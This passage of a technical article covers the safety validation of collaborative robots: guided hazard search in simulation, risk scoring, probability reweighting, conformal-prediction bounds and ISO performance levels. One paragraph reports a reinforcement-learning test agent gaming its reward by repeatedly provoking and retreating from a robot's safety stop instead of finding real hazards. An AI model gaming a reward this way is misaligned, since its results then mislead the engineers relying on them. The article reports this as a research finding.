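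Next, the search prioritises likely errors by counting how many basic slips separate a sequence from the correct one. A slip is inserting, omitting or replacing an action, or swapping two neighbouring actions. Putting the part down after the final wait instead of before it is one slip. A sequence with three replaced actions is three slips away, so the search tries it later. This count is the search's only measure of likelihood, and it is crude because all slips count equally. A hurried worker probably skips a wait far more often than he tries to pick up a second part, but each counts as one slip.

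The remaining step is a search guided by risk. The search first simulates the sequences at normal walking speed with the part in its normal place, and records how dangerous each run became. It then returns to the most dangerous sequences that have not yet crossed the limit for an unsafe state, and varies the speed and placement to make them more dangerous. It chooses these variations with the Nelder-Mead method, which keeps a few trial settings, discards the least dangerous one and tries a replacement on the far side of the others. After at most eight attempts, the search moves on to the next sequence.

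### A risk score without a probability

To compare runs automatically, Huck and colleagues replace an assessor's judgement with a score r:

- r = 0 if the robot moves more slowly than a critical speed, typically 250 millimetres per second.
- r = e^(−d) if the robot moves at least that fast and is d metres from the worker.
- r = F/F_max + 1 if the robot moves at least that fast and touches the worker, where F is the estimated collision force and F_max is the limit for that part of the body.

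The simulator computes r at every time step, and the highest value becomes the score for the whole run.

| Situation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast robot, 2 m away | e^(−2) | 0.14 |
| Fast robot, 0.5 m away | e^(−0.5) | 0.61 |
| Fast robot, contact at half the force limit | 0.5 + 1 | 1.5 |
| Fast robot, contact at 1.5 times the force limit | 1.5 + 1 | 2.5 |
| Slow robot, any distance or contact | none | 0 |

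The added 1 ensures that every contact scores higher than every near miss. In the example, the researchers classed a state as unsafe if it scored above 1.7, or 70 per cent of the force limit. The near-miss scores guide the search. If all runs without contact scored 0, a run in which the worker came within 10 centimetres of the arm would score the same as one in which the worker stayed across the room.

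The score leaves out some factors that affect danger. An arm half a metre away scores 0.61 whether it is approaching or retreating. An arm moving at 200 millimetres per second scores 0 even if it is crushing a hand against a table. Engineers concerned about trapped hands would need to add a case for them, because the search will otherwise treat such runs as harmless.

More importantly, the score doesn't account for probability. A collision at 1.5 times the limit scores 2.5 whether workers cause it every day or once in a career. *Simulation-based Testing for Early Safety-Validation of Robot Systems* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method that left probability out deliberately. Its search algorithm came from a technique that also rewards probable actions, but Huck and colleagues dropped that part of the reward because they wanted to find hazards regardless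 of how probable they were. This is sensible for a search, since a designer would want to know about a rare crushing accident. But the resulting score measures only how close a run came to harm and how hard the contact was. That covers the severity part of risk as ISO 12100 defines it, but someone still has to estimate the probability of harm.

### What guidance gains

Huck and colleagues built safety flaws into the cell with the driverless vehicle and compared their guided search with a random search of the same 266 sequences. With 500 simulation runs, the guided search found 34 dangerous sequences on average and the random search found 26.7. Over ten repetitions, even the worst guided search found more dangerous sequences (30) than the best random search (29).

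With 300 runs, the search lost its advantage, finding 16.9 dangerous sequences against 17.2 for random search. This is probably because it reserves up to 60 per cent of its runs for a first pass, which tries each sequence once. With 500 runs, the first pass covers all 266 sequences and leaves 234 runs for making the worst ones worse. With 300 runs, it ends after 180 sequences, so the search never tries the other 86. The dangerous sequences it found were closer to normal work, averaging 2.6 slips against 3.0 for random search, which may matter more to a designer than the number found.

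A small change to the guidance can also make the search less effective than random search. When the researchers chose sequences for the second pass at random, with a higher probability for riskier ones, the search found only 23.7 dangerous sequences in 500 runs because it spent too many runs on sequences that were never going to become dangerous. Nobody knows how many dangerous sequences the cell contained, because the researchers did not have the computing time for an exhaustive search, so the figure of 34 could be nearly all of them or only half.

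Guided search helps most when a hazard requires a particular series of movements. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) describes six robot workplaces designed with one flaw each, such as an opening through which a worker could reach the robot. A virtual human made eight movements in a row from a list of 36, which allows about 2.8 trillion sequences. In ten attempts per workplace, the guided search missed the flaw once and the random search missed it seven times.

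A search algorithm that learns from a score can also learn to raise that score without finding the most dangerous situations. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), a virtual worker tried to provoke collisions with a mobile robot and earned points at every time step for being close to it while it moved. The algorithm learned to collect more points without a collision by walking the worker up to the robot until the laser scanner triggered a stop, stepping back so that the robot restarted, and repeating this until time ran out. The researchers solved the problem by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each run. If they had looked only at the average score, they might have mistaken the long series of medium risks for progress.

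### Many failures of the same kind

Engineers can't judge a search by the number of failures alone, since it may find the same accident hundreds of times. Adigun, Huck and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-driven Online Testing and Test Case Diversity Analysis for ML-enabled Critical Systems*, examined this problem in a simulated collaborative robot cell. They used several search algorithms to look for violations of the cell's safety requirements in closed-loop runs. Then they clustered the test cases that led to hazards by similarity and used interpretable machine learning to analyse their diversity.

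The study's replication package contains files for four search methods, labelled ES, GA, SA and RS. These abbreviations normally stand for evolution strategy, genetic algorithm, simulated annealing and random search. Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms create new tests by altering or combining the most dangerous earlier ones. Simulated annealing changes one test at a time and sometimes accepts a less dangerous version, so that it can keep searching when small changes no longer make the test more dangerous. Random search is the baseline.

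Adigun and colleagues found that using risk metrics to generate tests was effective. They also ranked the algorithms by the diversity of the hazards each one found, and concluded that choosing an algorithm only by the number of failures it finds can be misleading. In an invented example, one search finds 200 failures, all involving a worker reaching across the belt in the dark. Another finds 40, of which 30 are of that kind, six involve a fast belt and four involve a worker leaning over the boxes. Although the second search finds fewer failures, it shows the engineers two more problems to solve after they have repaired the lighting.

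In the mobile-robot study, the learning search with the corrected reward found more collisions than random search in 24 of 27 comparisons. The researchers sorted the collisions into eight or nine types by direction, speed and whether the laser scanner had triggered. Across nine test settings, the learning search found 62 of 78 possible types, and random search found 59. The learning search therefore rediscovered known types of collision much more often, but found hardly any more types than random search. Huck and colleagues see some value in the repetition, because a type that turns up many times is less likely to escape notice.

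Results from other fields are similar. Random testing produced the most varied scenarios but the fewest critical ones in *DiCriTest* (2025), a study of decision-making agents. In the tests of robot arms with learned vision, a genetic algorithm found 50 per cent more failures than random search in one task and 26 per cent more in another. The algorithm had no advantage at first, because it starts from random tests and needs some failures to learn from.

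The diversity of failures is harder to measure than their number because it depends on what counts as a different accident. If the mobile-robot researchers had also sorted collisions by the body part involved, the totals would have changed, and perhaps the ranking too. A useful definition for a safety engineer is that two failures differ if they need different remedies. It also makes sense to make some of the runs random, which takes little effort and guards against a guided search that keeps returning to the first failure it found.

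### Turning test runs into rules

To use a list of several thousand failed runs, a designer needs to know what they have in common. The decision tree shows this by splitting the runs repeatedly, each time by the question that best separates failed runs from successful ones.

Suppose a guided search of the sorting cell has completed 10,000 runs, half of them with an illuminance below 100 lux because dark runs kept producing high scores. Of the 5,000 dark runs, 4,500 failed, compared with five of the 5,000 brighter ones. The tree can use a standard measure of how mixed a group is, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs in the group that failed. This measure is 0 when all runs have the same outcome and 0.5 when they are evenly split.

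Before any split, the failure rate p is 0.4505 and the mixture is 0.495. Splitting the runs at an illuminance of 100 lux gives a dark group with a mixture of 0.18 and a bright group with a mixture of 0.002, for an average of 0.091. If splitting on belt speed instead gave two halves with failure rates of 48 and 42 per cent, the average would be 0.493, almost no improvement. The tree therefore splits on illuminance first.

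The 100-lux rule in the published tree has the same form, and the precision of such a threshold depends on how closely the simulated runs are spaced around it. If the search tried 60 lux and 140 lux but nothing in between, any threshold between them would separate the runs equally well. The engineers should simulate more runs near 100 lux before setting a light sensor to that value.

The tree also provides very little information about good light. Five failures among 5,000 runs are too few to support a reliable second question, so the tree will probably label the good-light branch "compliant". That label would be a mistake in practice, because the cell spends nearly all its time in good light.

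### From a share of failures to a probability

In the invented search, 4,505 of 10,000 runs failed, or about 45 per cent. This number mostly reflects where the search chose to look. Had it spent 90 per cent of its runs in the dark, the share would have been 81 per cent for exactly the same cell. To get a probability, engineers have to weight the failure rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs at work:

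P(failure) = P(failure | dark) × P(dark) + P(failure | light) × P(light).

If the lamp is out 0.1 per cent of the time, this gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.0019, or about 0.19 per cent.

| | Dark | Light | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate within the condition | 90% | 0.1% | |
| Share of the search's runs | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Contribution to failures in the search | 45% | 0.05% | 45.05% |
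| Share of working time | 0.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Contribution to failures at work | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.19% |

The search overstated the probability of failure by a factor of more than 200 and was also a misleading guide to priorities. Nearly all the failures in the search happened in the dark, but slightly more than half of the failures in actual operation would happen in good light. A perfect backup lamp would therefore remove less than half of the risk. If one run represents a working cycle of 30 seconds, a failure probability of 0.19 per cent means that the cell would violate its distance limit about once every four and a half hours.

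The result depends heavily on the weights. If the lamp is out 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.1 per cent, the probability rises fivefold to about 1 per cent, even though the network is unchanged. A light meter can be used to measure how often the lamp is out. It is much harder to find out how often workers skip a wait or reach across the belt, and counting the slips in a sequence doesn't give that frequency. The weights should also apply to combinations of conditions, since people reach in more often when the lamp has failed and the arm needs help.

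Reweighting also requires the 90 per cent to be the failure rate of ordinary dark runs. A guided search selects the worst hand positions and walking speeds among dark runs, so its failure rate in the dark is also too high. In principle, engineers can correct for this by giving each run x the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how likely the run is at work and q(x) is how likely the search was to choose it. In the two-condition example, a dark run has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and a bright run 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Adding up the weights of the failed runs and dividing by 10,000 again gives 0.19 per cent.

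When a search learns as it goes, q(x) is usually unknown, because each choice depends on the results of all earlier runs. A simpler method has two stages. Engineers first use the guided search to find which conditions matter. They then simulate a new batch with a fixed number of runs in each condition, drawing everything else at random in realistic proportions, and calculate the estimate from this batch alone. In this example, the new batch should contain many more bright runs, because five failures are too few for a precise rate and account for more than half of the estimate.

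### Has the search looked everywhere?

When a search stops finding new hazards, there may be none left, or the search may have missed some. Huck and colleagues stress that their method can show that a cell is unsafe but can't guarantee that it is safe. Engineers can partly check how thorough the testing was by measuring situation coverage. They list the elements that make up a situation and count how many combinations of them have occurred during testing.

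For the sorting cell, the list might contain three yes-or-no elements: the light is below 100 lux, the belt is faster than 0.3 metres per second, and a hand is within reach of the arm. These form three pairs with four possible combinations each, or twelve in total. A test campaign run entirely in the dark can cover at most eight of the twelve, or 67 per cent. From that figure, the engineers could tell that bright runs were missing, even if the campaign had found thousands of failures.

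*SASSI* (Lesage and Alexander, 2021) applied this idea to a simulated cell in which an arm carries parts between a workbench and a welder. The elements came from a safety analysis that lists hazards, such as a collision, and unsafe control actions, such as moving the arm while somebody is in the way. Random search and five guided searches each had 1,000 runs. All six triggered every hazard and unsafe action on the list and covered between 54 and 55 per cent of the paired combinations.

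Guidance therefore brought no real benefit in this cell, but the test was too easy to show whether it helps in general. The cell was so dangerous that only one of the six searches found any configuration without a problem. Lesage and Alexander call for a comparison in a safer cell. The low coverage figure also understates how much the searches covered, because it counts combinations that are physically impossible, such as an operator standing at the bench and the welder at the same time. Engineers have to remove these before they can interpret the percentage.

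The runs were more useful for correcting the safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to precede every hazard, which would have given the search early warning signs to look for. In several runs, no such action occurred before the hazard. For example, an operator could collide with a stationary arm, but the analysis listed no unsafe action for this because it did not treat the operator's movement as a control action. The simulation also showed that the arm could reach outside the cell and hit somebody there. However, even a campaign that covers every listed factor can miss one that is not on the list, such as dark gloves.

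### The gap between simulator and workplace

The accuracy of a simulated probability depends on the simulator. Ul Haq and colleagues checked part of the gap between simulated and real images before they compared their two kinds of test. They generated 100 simulated drives and matched 92 of them to stretches of real video with similar steering. For the Autumn network, the average error on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in 97 per cent of the pairs. For Chauffeur, the figure was only 69 per cent, and in all the remaining pairs the error was larger on the simulated images. The simulator was therefore a good substitute for real video when testing Autumn but overstated Chauffeur's errors, possibly because Chauffeur had been fitted too closely to the texture of real images.

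Weather is harder to simulate. Lambertenghi and colleagues used three software models of fog for their lidar data. On average, the car's perception system kept 77 per cent of its detections with one model, 88 per cent with another and 95 per cent with the third. The models' severity levels are not calibrated against each other, so none of these figures is necessarily wrong, but a claim that a system "works in fog" means little without the name of the fog model. Detailed models can also be too slow. Two snow models needed about 22 and 36 seconds to process a single lidar scan, but the car had to handle five scans per second. The researchers' own approximation took less than 2 milliseconds.

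The same conflict arises in robot cells. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes it as a fundamental trade-off, since every added detail multiplies the number of behaviours to search. In the cell with the driverless vehicle, the virtual worker always walked the same path, so the search could not find accidents caused by the worker taking a shortcut. A simulator can also produce accidents that would never happen. The virtual-human study counted a contact as dangerous even if the robot was moving away from the person, so its method requires a human to replay each case and decide whether it is realistic.

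Engineers can narrow the gap with a few measurements in the real cell. With the arm switched off, they could place a dummy hand above the belt at 50, 100 and 300 lux, record how often the network misses it, and compare that rate with the simulator's prediction for the same positions. If the network misses the hand three times as often as predicted in good light, the estimate of 0.1 per cent for bright runs is probably too low. Engineers could not tell from this comparison how much too low, because a missed hand leads to a violation only if the arm is moving towards it at that moment.

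## Can the rate of dangerous failures be bounded with a number?

The rate of dangerous failures can be bounded with a number, but only for a stated set of conditions. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) puts an upper limit of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour on the dangerous failures of a system that tracks a worker with cameras and neural networks, which is just within the usual target for collaborative robots. The limit is based on recordings of one test person who is seldom near the robot, so the rate in a real workplace could easily be higher.

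### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related machine controls, assigns safety functions a level from a to e. A safety function is one whose failure would immediately increase risk, such as a protective stop. Designers choose the required level from the severity, exposure and chance of avoidance in the ISO 12100 risk estimate, as IFA (2017) explains in its guide to the standard. They have to show that the control system reaches this level. Part of the evidence is the system's dangerous failure rate, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, written PFH_D.

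| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The times are for a machine that runs day and night. By comparison, the hypothetical sorting cell that broke its distance limit every four and a half hours had about 0.2 violations per hour, though most would not have led to contact.

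Earlier editions of the robot standard ISO 10218 required level d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition largely drops this rule and gives each function a default level, which designers may change after a more comprehensive risk assessment. The default for a protective stop is still d, so d remains the natural target for a system that must stop a robot before it reaches somebody.

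Designers calculate the rate of dangerous failures for relays and valves from data on how long the parts last. In March 2026 ISO published a technical report on doing this with Markov models, but the report does not cover the requirements for software. A neural network does not miss a hand because it has worn out, and it will miss the hand again if it receives the same image. Its failure rate therefore has to come from another source, most obviously testing.

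### Three million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the test must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

e^(−t/1,000,000) = 0.05, so t = 1,000,000 × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 million hours.

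Running day and night, one cell would take 342 years to accumulate the required hours, about three million, and a hundred identical cells would take nearly three and a half years. A single failure raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours. Supporting the lower end of level d, one dangerous failure in ten million hours, would take 30 million hours without a failure.

These hours count only for an unchanged system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair could do. Engineers therefore need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version. Retraining a network raises the same problem. CORAL's classifier changes with every demonstration, so the test would keep restarting and never finish.

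### Conformal prediction

Thumm and colleagues needed far less than three million hours of recordings because they split the problem in two and measured only one part on real people. For that part, they used conformal prediction, which puts a margin around a prediction so that the truth falls inside it with a chosen probability.

Say a network predicts the position of a worker's wrist. Engineers take 99 cases that the network has not trained on, measure how far off each prediction is, and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in this ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest error. If that error is 8 centimetres, a sphere with a radius of 8 centimetres around the predicted position will contain the real wrist 95 per cent of the time.

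With n calibration cases and a tolerated miss rate ε, engineers sort the errors from smallest to largest and set the margin to the error at position (1 − ε)(n + 1), rounded up. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 cases, and with exactly that many, the margin equals the largest error.

A fixed margin is larger than necessary for a wrist in plain view, which is easier to locate than one half hidden behind a box. Many networks can also estimate the spread of their errors, so engineers can divide each error by its estimated spread and rank the scores. If the threshold score is 3, a wrist with an estimated spread of 2 centimetres gets a sphere with a radius of 6 centimetres, and one with a spread of 10 centimetres gets a radius of 30.

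The method works for any network and any distribution of errors, but it requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the cases would have been equally likely. A new camera angle or a darker room breaks this condition. The coverage is also only an average. If one worker in ten wears gloves, spheres that contain 99 per cent of bare wrists and 60 per cent of gloved ones still contain 95 per cent of wrists overall.

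### From camera images to spheres

In the system of Thumm and colleagues, a network finds 13 body joints in the images from two cameras and estimates the uncertainty of each position. The software combines the two views into 3D positions. A second network uses the last 50 frames (two seconds) to predict the joint positions in the next ten (0.4 seconds). Conformal prediction turns the 130 predicted positions into spheres, each with an intended coverage of 99.99 per cent. A controller called SARA shield then lets the robot continue only if it can stop before reaching any space that the person might occupy.

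The data came from Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement. The researchers trained the motion predictor on five people, used a sixth for validation and calibration, and tested on a seventh. The spheres missed 0.016 per cent of the test person's joint positions, against a target of 0.01 per cent. Calibrating on one person and testing on another may already have weakened the coverage a little.

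The learned spheres are smaller than those from the conventional method, so the robot has to give way to the worker less often. Under ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, designers assume that any part of the body can move at 2 metres per second in any direction. Spheres calculated that way had a median volume of 0.686 cubic metres (a radius of about 55 centimetres), compared with 0.090 cubic metres (about 28 centimetres) for the learned ones.

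### How the researchers reach 9.5 in ten million

Thumm and colleagues count a dangerous failure, D, when the robot touches the person during a movement that the controller had judged safe. If every joint is inside its sphere, the controller's check rules this out. A dangerous failure therefore requires a prediction failure, F, in which at least one joint is outside its sphere. This gives

PFH_D = N × P(F) × P(D | F),

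where N is the number of control cycles per hour. The formula does not require the cycles to be independent, because expected numbers of failures add up either way.

The controller checks the robot's path every 4 milliseconds, so N is 3,600 / 0.004 = 900,000.

To bound P(F), the researchers counted 436 prediction failures on the test person. Consecutive predictions share 49 of their 50 input frames, so a thousand of them contain much less information than a thousand separate movements. The researchers therefore measured how strongly failures cluster in time, reduced the sample size accordingly, and calculated an upper limit of 0.0130.

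For P(D | F), they replayed the failed predictions in simulation. They placed the person at a random position and orientation within 10 metres of the robot, at a random moment of a recorded pick-and-place movement, and checked for contact. In 265 billion placements they found four contacts. The raw share is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but four events could be a lucky result. The researchers wanted 99.999 per cent confidence in the final figure, and at that level four observed contacts are compatible with an expected number of up to about 21.5. Dividing by 265 billion gives an upper limit of 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The product is

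900,000 × 0.0130 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The split greatly reduces the testing needed. Because at most 1.3 per cent of predictions fail, replaying 265 billion failures is equivalent to testing about 20 trillion control cycles, or 23 million hours of operation.

The researchers evaluated three other versions in the same way.

| Version | Median volume of a sphere (m³) | Upper limit on P(F) | Contacts | Bound per hour |
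|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that grow at 2 m/s (ISO 13855) | 0.686 | 0.0029 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated for the whole prediction at once | 0.413 | 0.0005 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Calibrated for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 0.0130 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Not calibrated | 0.011 | 0.180 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The uncalibrated version uses the network's own uncertainty estimates without correction and assumes that errors follow a normal distribution. Its spheres should also have missed 0.01 per cent of joint positions, but they missed 0.68 per cent. The resulting bound is one dangerous failure in about 62 hours, which is about 16,000 times the rate that level d allows.

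The main result barely meets level d. With five contacts instead of four, the bound would have been 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, which is outside that level. However, 99.999 per cent is a strict confidence level, and at 95 per cent the same four contacts would give a bound of at most 4.5 × 10⁻⁷. The version calibrated for the whole prediction has a much wider margin, and its median sphere is still smaller than the conventional one. But its largest spheres have about twice the volume of the conventional ones, so the robot would sometimes have to stop for a worker who is well out of reach.

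### Where a workplace would differ from the test

The large number of placements is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation replayed the same 436 failures about 600 million times each. The upper limit on P(D | F) accounts for chance in where the person stood, but not in which failures the recordings contained. A type of failure that makes up one in a thousand failures would have about a 65 per cent chance of not appearing among the 436. If it were as dangerous as the average failure of the uncalibrated version, with one contact in 11 million placements, it would add 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, more than the whole allowance for level d.

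All 436 come from one person. The correction for overlapping frames accounts for repetition within that person's recordings, but not for how a taller worker or one in loose overalls might move. Thumm and colleagues call for an evaluation on a larger and more diverse set of movements.

These recordings also contain no robot. In a real cell, the arm may hide the worker's hand from the cameras just when the two are close, but the simulation assumes that prediction failures are equally common at every distance. If they were ten times as common near the arm, the bound would rise roughly tenfold and the system would drop to level b. Assuming a uniform failure rate is the same error as multiplying overall exposure by overall error rate in the sorting cell with the failed lamp.

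The researchers removed all test data in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the conventional model they were comparing against assumes this never happens. The bound therefore does not cover faster movements, such as snatching at a falling component.

The simulated person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If contacts rise in proportion to that time, the bound would exceed the limit for level d at 2.5 minutes per hour. If a worker at a shared bench spent half of every hour in the robot's path, the bound would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is level a. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present. Handling people who enter and leave the workspace remains future work.

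When the system was tested with a real robot arm, the arm stopped before the worker could reach it in every test. The calculated bound does not apply to this trial, because it used one depth camera instead of the two used to collect the data.

### Necessary but not sufficient for level d

Thumm and colleagues state that even a perfect estimate of this rate would not qualify the system for level d. ISO 13849-1 also has requirements for the control system's structure, its ability to detect its own faults, and its protection against systematic faults and against causes that disable several parts at once. For such shared causes, IFA describes a points system in which designers need at least 65 of 100 points for measures such as protection from overheating. The usual structure for level d in robots has been Category 3, in which no single fault may disable the safety function. The camera system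 has one processing channel and no spare hardware, so it cannot meet Category 3 on its own.

The new robot standard may be more flexible about structure. In KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the 2024 draft, two employees of the control-system manufacturer describe an alternative to Category 3 for systems with a dangerous failure rate below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ is more than twice that limit.

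The dangerous failure rates of a safety function's parts also have to be added together. The calculation covers prediction errors but not a broken camera, a crashed computer or a worn brake. If prediction errors use up 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ of an allowance of 10⁻⁶, only 5 × 10⁻⁸ remains for all the other parts combined, which would then have to meet level e.

An assessor could also object to counting contacts. Designers already consider exposure when they choose the required level, which may be lower if a person is rarely near the robot. Counting contacts credits the camera system for the same rare exposure again, because most of its prediction failures occur while the simulated person is far away. Without that second credit, the rate would be much higher, although many of the failures are probably too small to matter even at close range.

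Finally, there are no agreed rules for the network itself. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German accident insurers, notes that the section on software contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence. IFA warns more generally that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if designers have overlooked fundamental problems, such as use in the wrong environment.

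### The limits of statistical testing

Computer scientists debated this question for ordinary software more than thirty years ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered aircraft systems that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing in a ten-hour flight. Testing ten copies of such a system at once, engineers would expect to wait about 114,000 years for one failure. Finding and removing faults does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the first six faults and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23, and that the last alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

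Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. If an observer has no prior knowledge of a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive a further t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). That probability is 50 per cent for another period of the same length and only 9 per cent for a period ten times as long. They also found that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins.

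Level d falls within the range that Butler and Finelli call "moderate reliability", between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ per hour, and their argument is mainly about rates below that. They accept that very low rates can be measured when a test runs much faster than the real system, although they think this would seldom help with real-time systems. The replayed placements are such a test, since a computer can check a position far faster than a worker can walk to it. Measuring P(F) cannot be sped up this way, because real people must move in front of real cameras at their normal speed.

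The critics do not claim a fixed limit either. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having set one and say that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Cheap computing had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, and they thought the doubt had shifted to whether the test set-up and the rule for what counts as a failure could be trusted. This description fits the camera study well, because its weak points are the recordings and the way the simulation places people, and another trillion placements would not improve either.

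Such doubts have often proved justified. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare are "so often wrong".

### What prior confidence can add

If test results alone are too weak, engineers can combine them with what they know about how the system was built. Bayesian inference does this by updating a prior distribution, which represents how probable each failure rate seemed before the test. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference they specify only the parts they can defend, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with those parts.

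Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic version. Suppose the assessor is confident to degree θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal g, and wants to show that it is below a less demanding limit b. The least favourable distribution places all of θ exactly at g and the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to expose. Expressed in hours, the confidence after t hours without failure is

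θe^(−gt) / (θe^(−gt) + (1 − θ)e^(−bt)).

With g = 10⁻⁷ and b = 10⁻⁶ per hour, the test needed for 95 per cent confidence in b depends heavily on θ.

| Confidence in g before the test | Hours without failure needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 94% | 210,000 |
| 95% | none |

If the prior confidence is 90 per cent, a test of 10,000 hours raises it to only 90.1 per cent. The method reduces the testing needed mostly by relying on the prior, as Littlewood and Strigini would expect.

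Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, are more optimistic. They argue that if engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults at all, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. The worst-case formula in Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, supports this, giving a probability of at least 96.4 per cent that the next 10n hours will be free of failures. Again, 95 of those percentage points come from the prior. Bloomfield and Rushby would use 10,000 hours of testing to justify the first 100,000 hours of operation, and use that experience to justify the next period. People who work with the system early face a higher estimated risk than those who come later, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable as long as the risk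 is tolerable from the start.

All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but real failures often come in clusters. For example, a lamp that stays off all afternoon can cause hundreds of misses in a row. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) warn that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they found that if an assessor doubts independence and was not confident enough at the outset, a long test without failures can eventually reduce confidence. This is because a very long run of successes also fits an unreliable system whose failures come in rare, long clusters.

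The main difficulty in applying conservative inference to a learned component is justifying the prior confidence that it has no faults. Such confidence comes from understanding a system's design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. For the camera system, it would be mistaken, because the system's predictions are known to fail. Conservative inference is therefore more useful for the conventional parts around a network than for the network itself.

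### Surrounding the network with simpler protection

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the learned component and guarding it with simpler systems that engineers can understand. This can reduce the testing needed to support a low failure rate. If the camera system puts the robot on a collision course at most once in 1,000 hours, and an independent laser scanner fails to stop it in at most one of 1,000 such cases, contact occurs at most once in a million hours. At 95 per cent confidence, engineers could support the first claim with 3,000 hours without failure, or about four months of continuous operation, and the second with 3,000 successful stops in a row.

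However, the two layers must not fail in the same situations, so a second camera with a separately trained network would be a poor choice. Suppose it is dark 1 per cent of the time, and each network misses 90 per cent of hands in the dark and 0.1 per cent in good light. Each then misses about 1 per cent overall. If they failed independently, both would miss the same hand once in 10,000 times, but they would actually do so about once in 120, nearly always in the dark. Littlewood and Strigini describe this mechanism for programs written by separate teams. When one program fails, the input is more likely to be difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

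A laser scanner does not need room light, so it should share fewer failures with a camera. Dust or an awkward reflection could still affect both. If the scanner missed 1 per cent of the cases in which the camera system had failed, instead of 0.1 per cent, the combined failure rate would be ten times too high. Engineers can estimate this share only by testing the scanner in situations where the cameras fail. A guided search in simulation can help them find those situations.

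The guard also limits what the network can contribute. If the scanner stops the robot at the conventional distance, the robot never gets close enough to the worker for the smaller spheres to matter. To benefit from them, designers need a last layer that either acts later or makes contact harmless. A cap on the robot's speed and force makes contact harmless without having to detect the worker.

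## How do distance and force limits reduce the harm from a wrong prediction?

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains that separation monitoring and force limiting both cap the robot's speed. The cap depends on the person's distance from the robot in separation monitoring, and on how hard a collision would be in force limiting. Separation monitoring requires the person's position, and if a network supplies it, the network's errors affect the safeguard itself.

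### The protective distance

The protective distance is the shortest gap allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for collaborative robots, and Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, explain it term by term:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

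Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and needs another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
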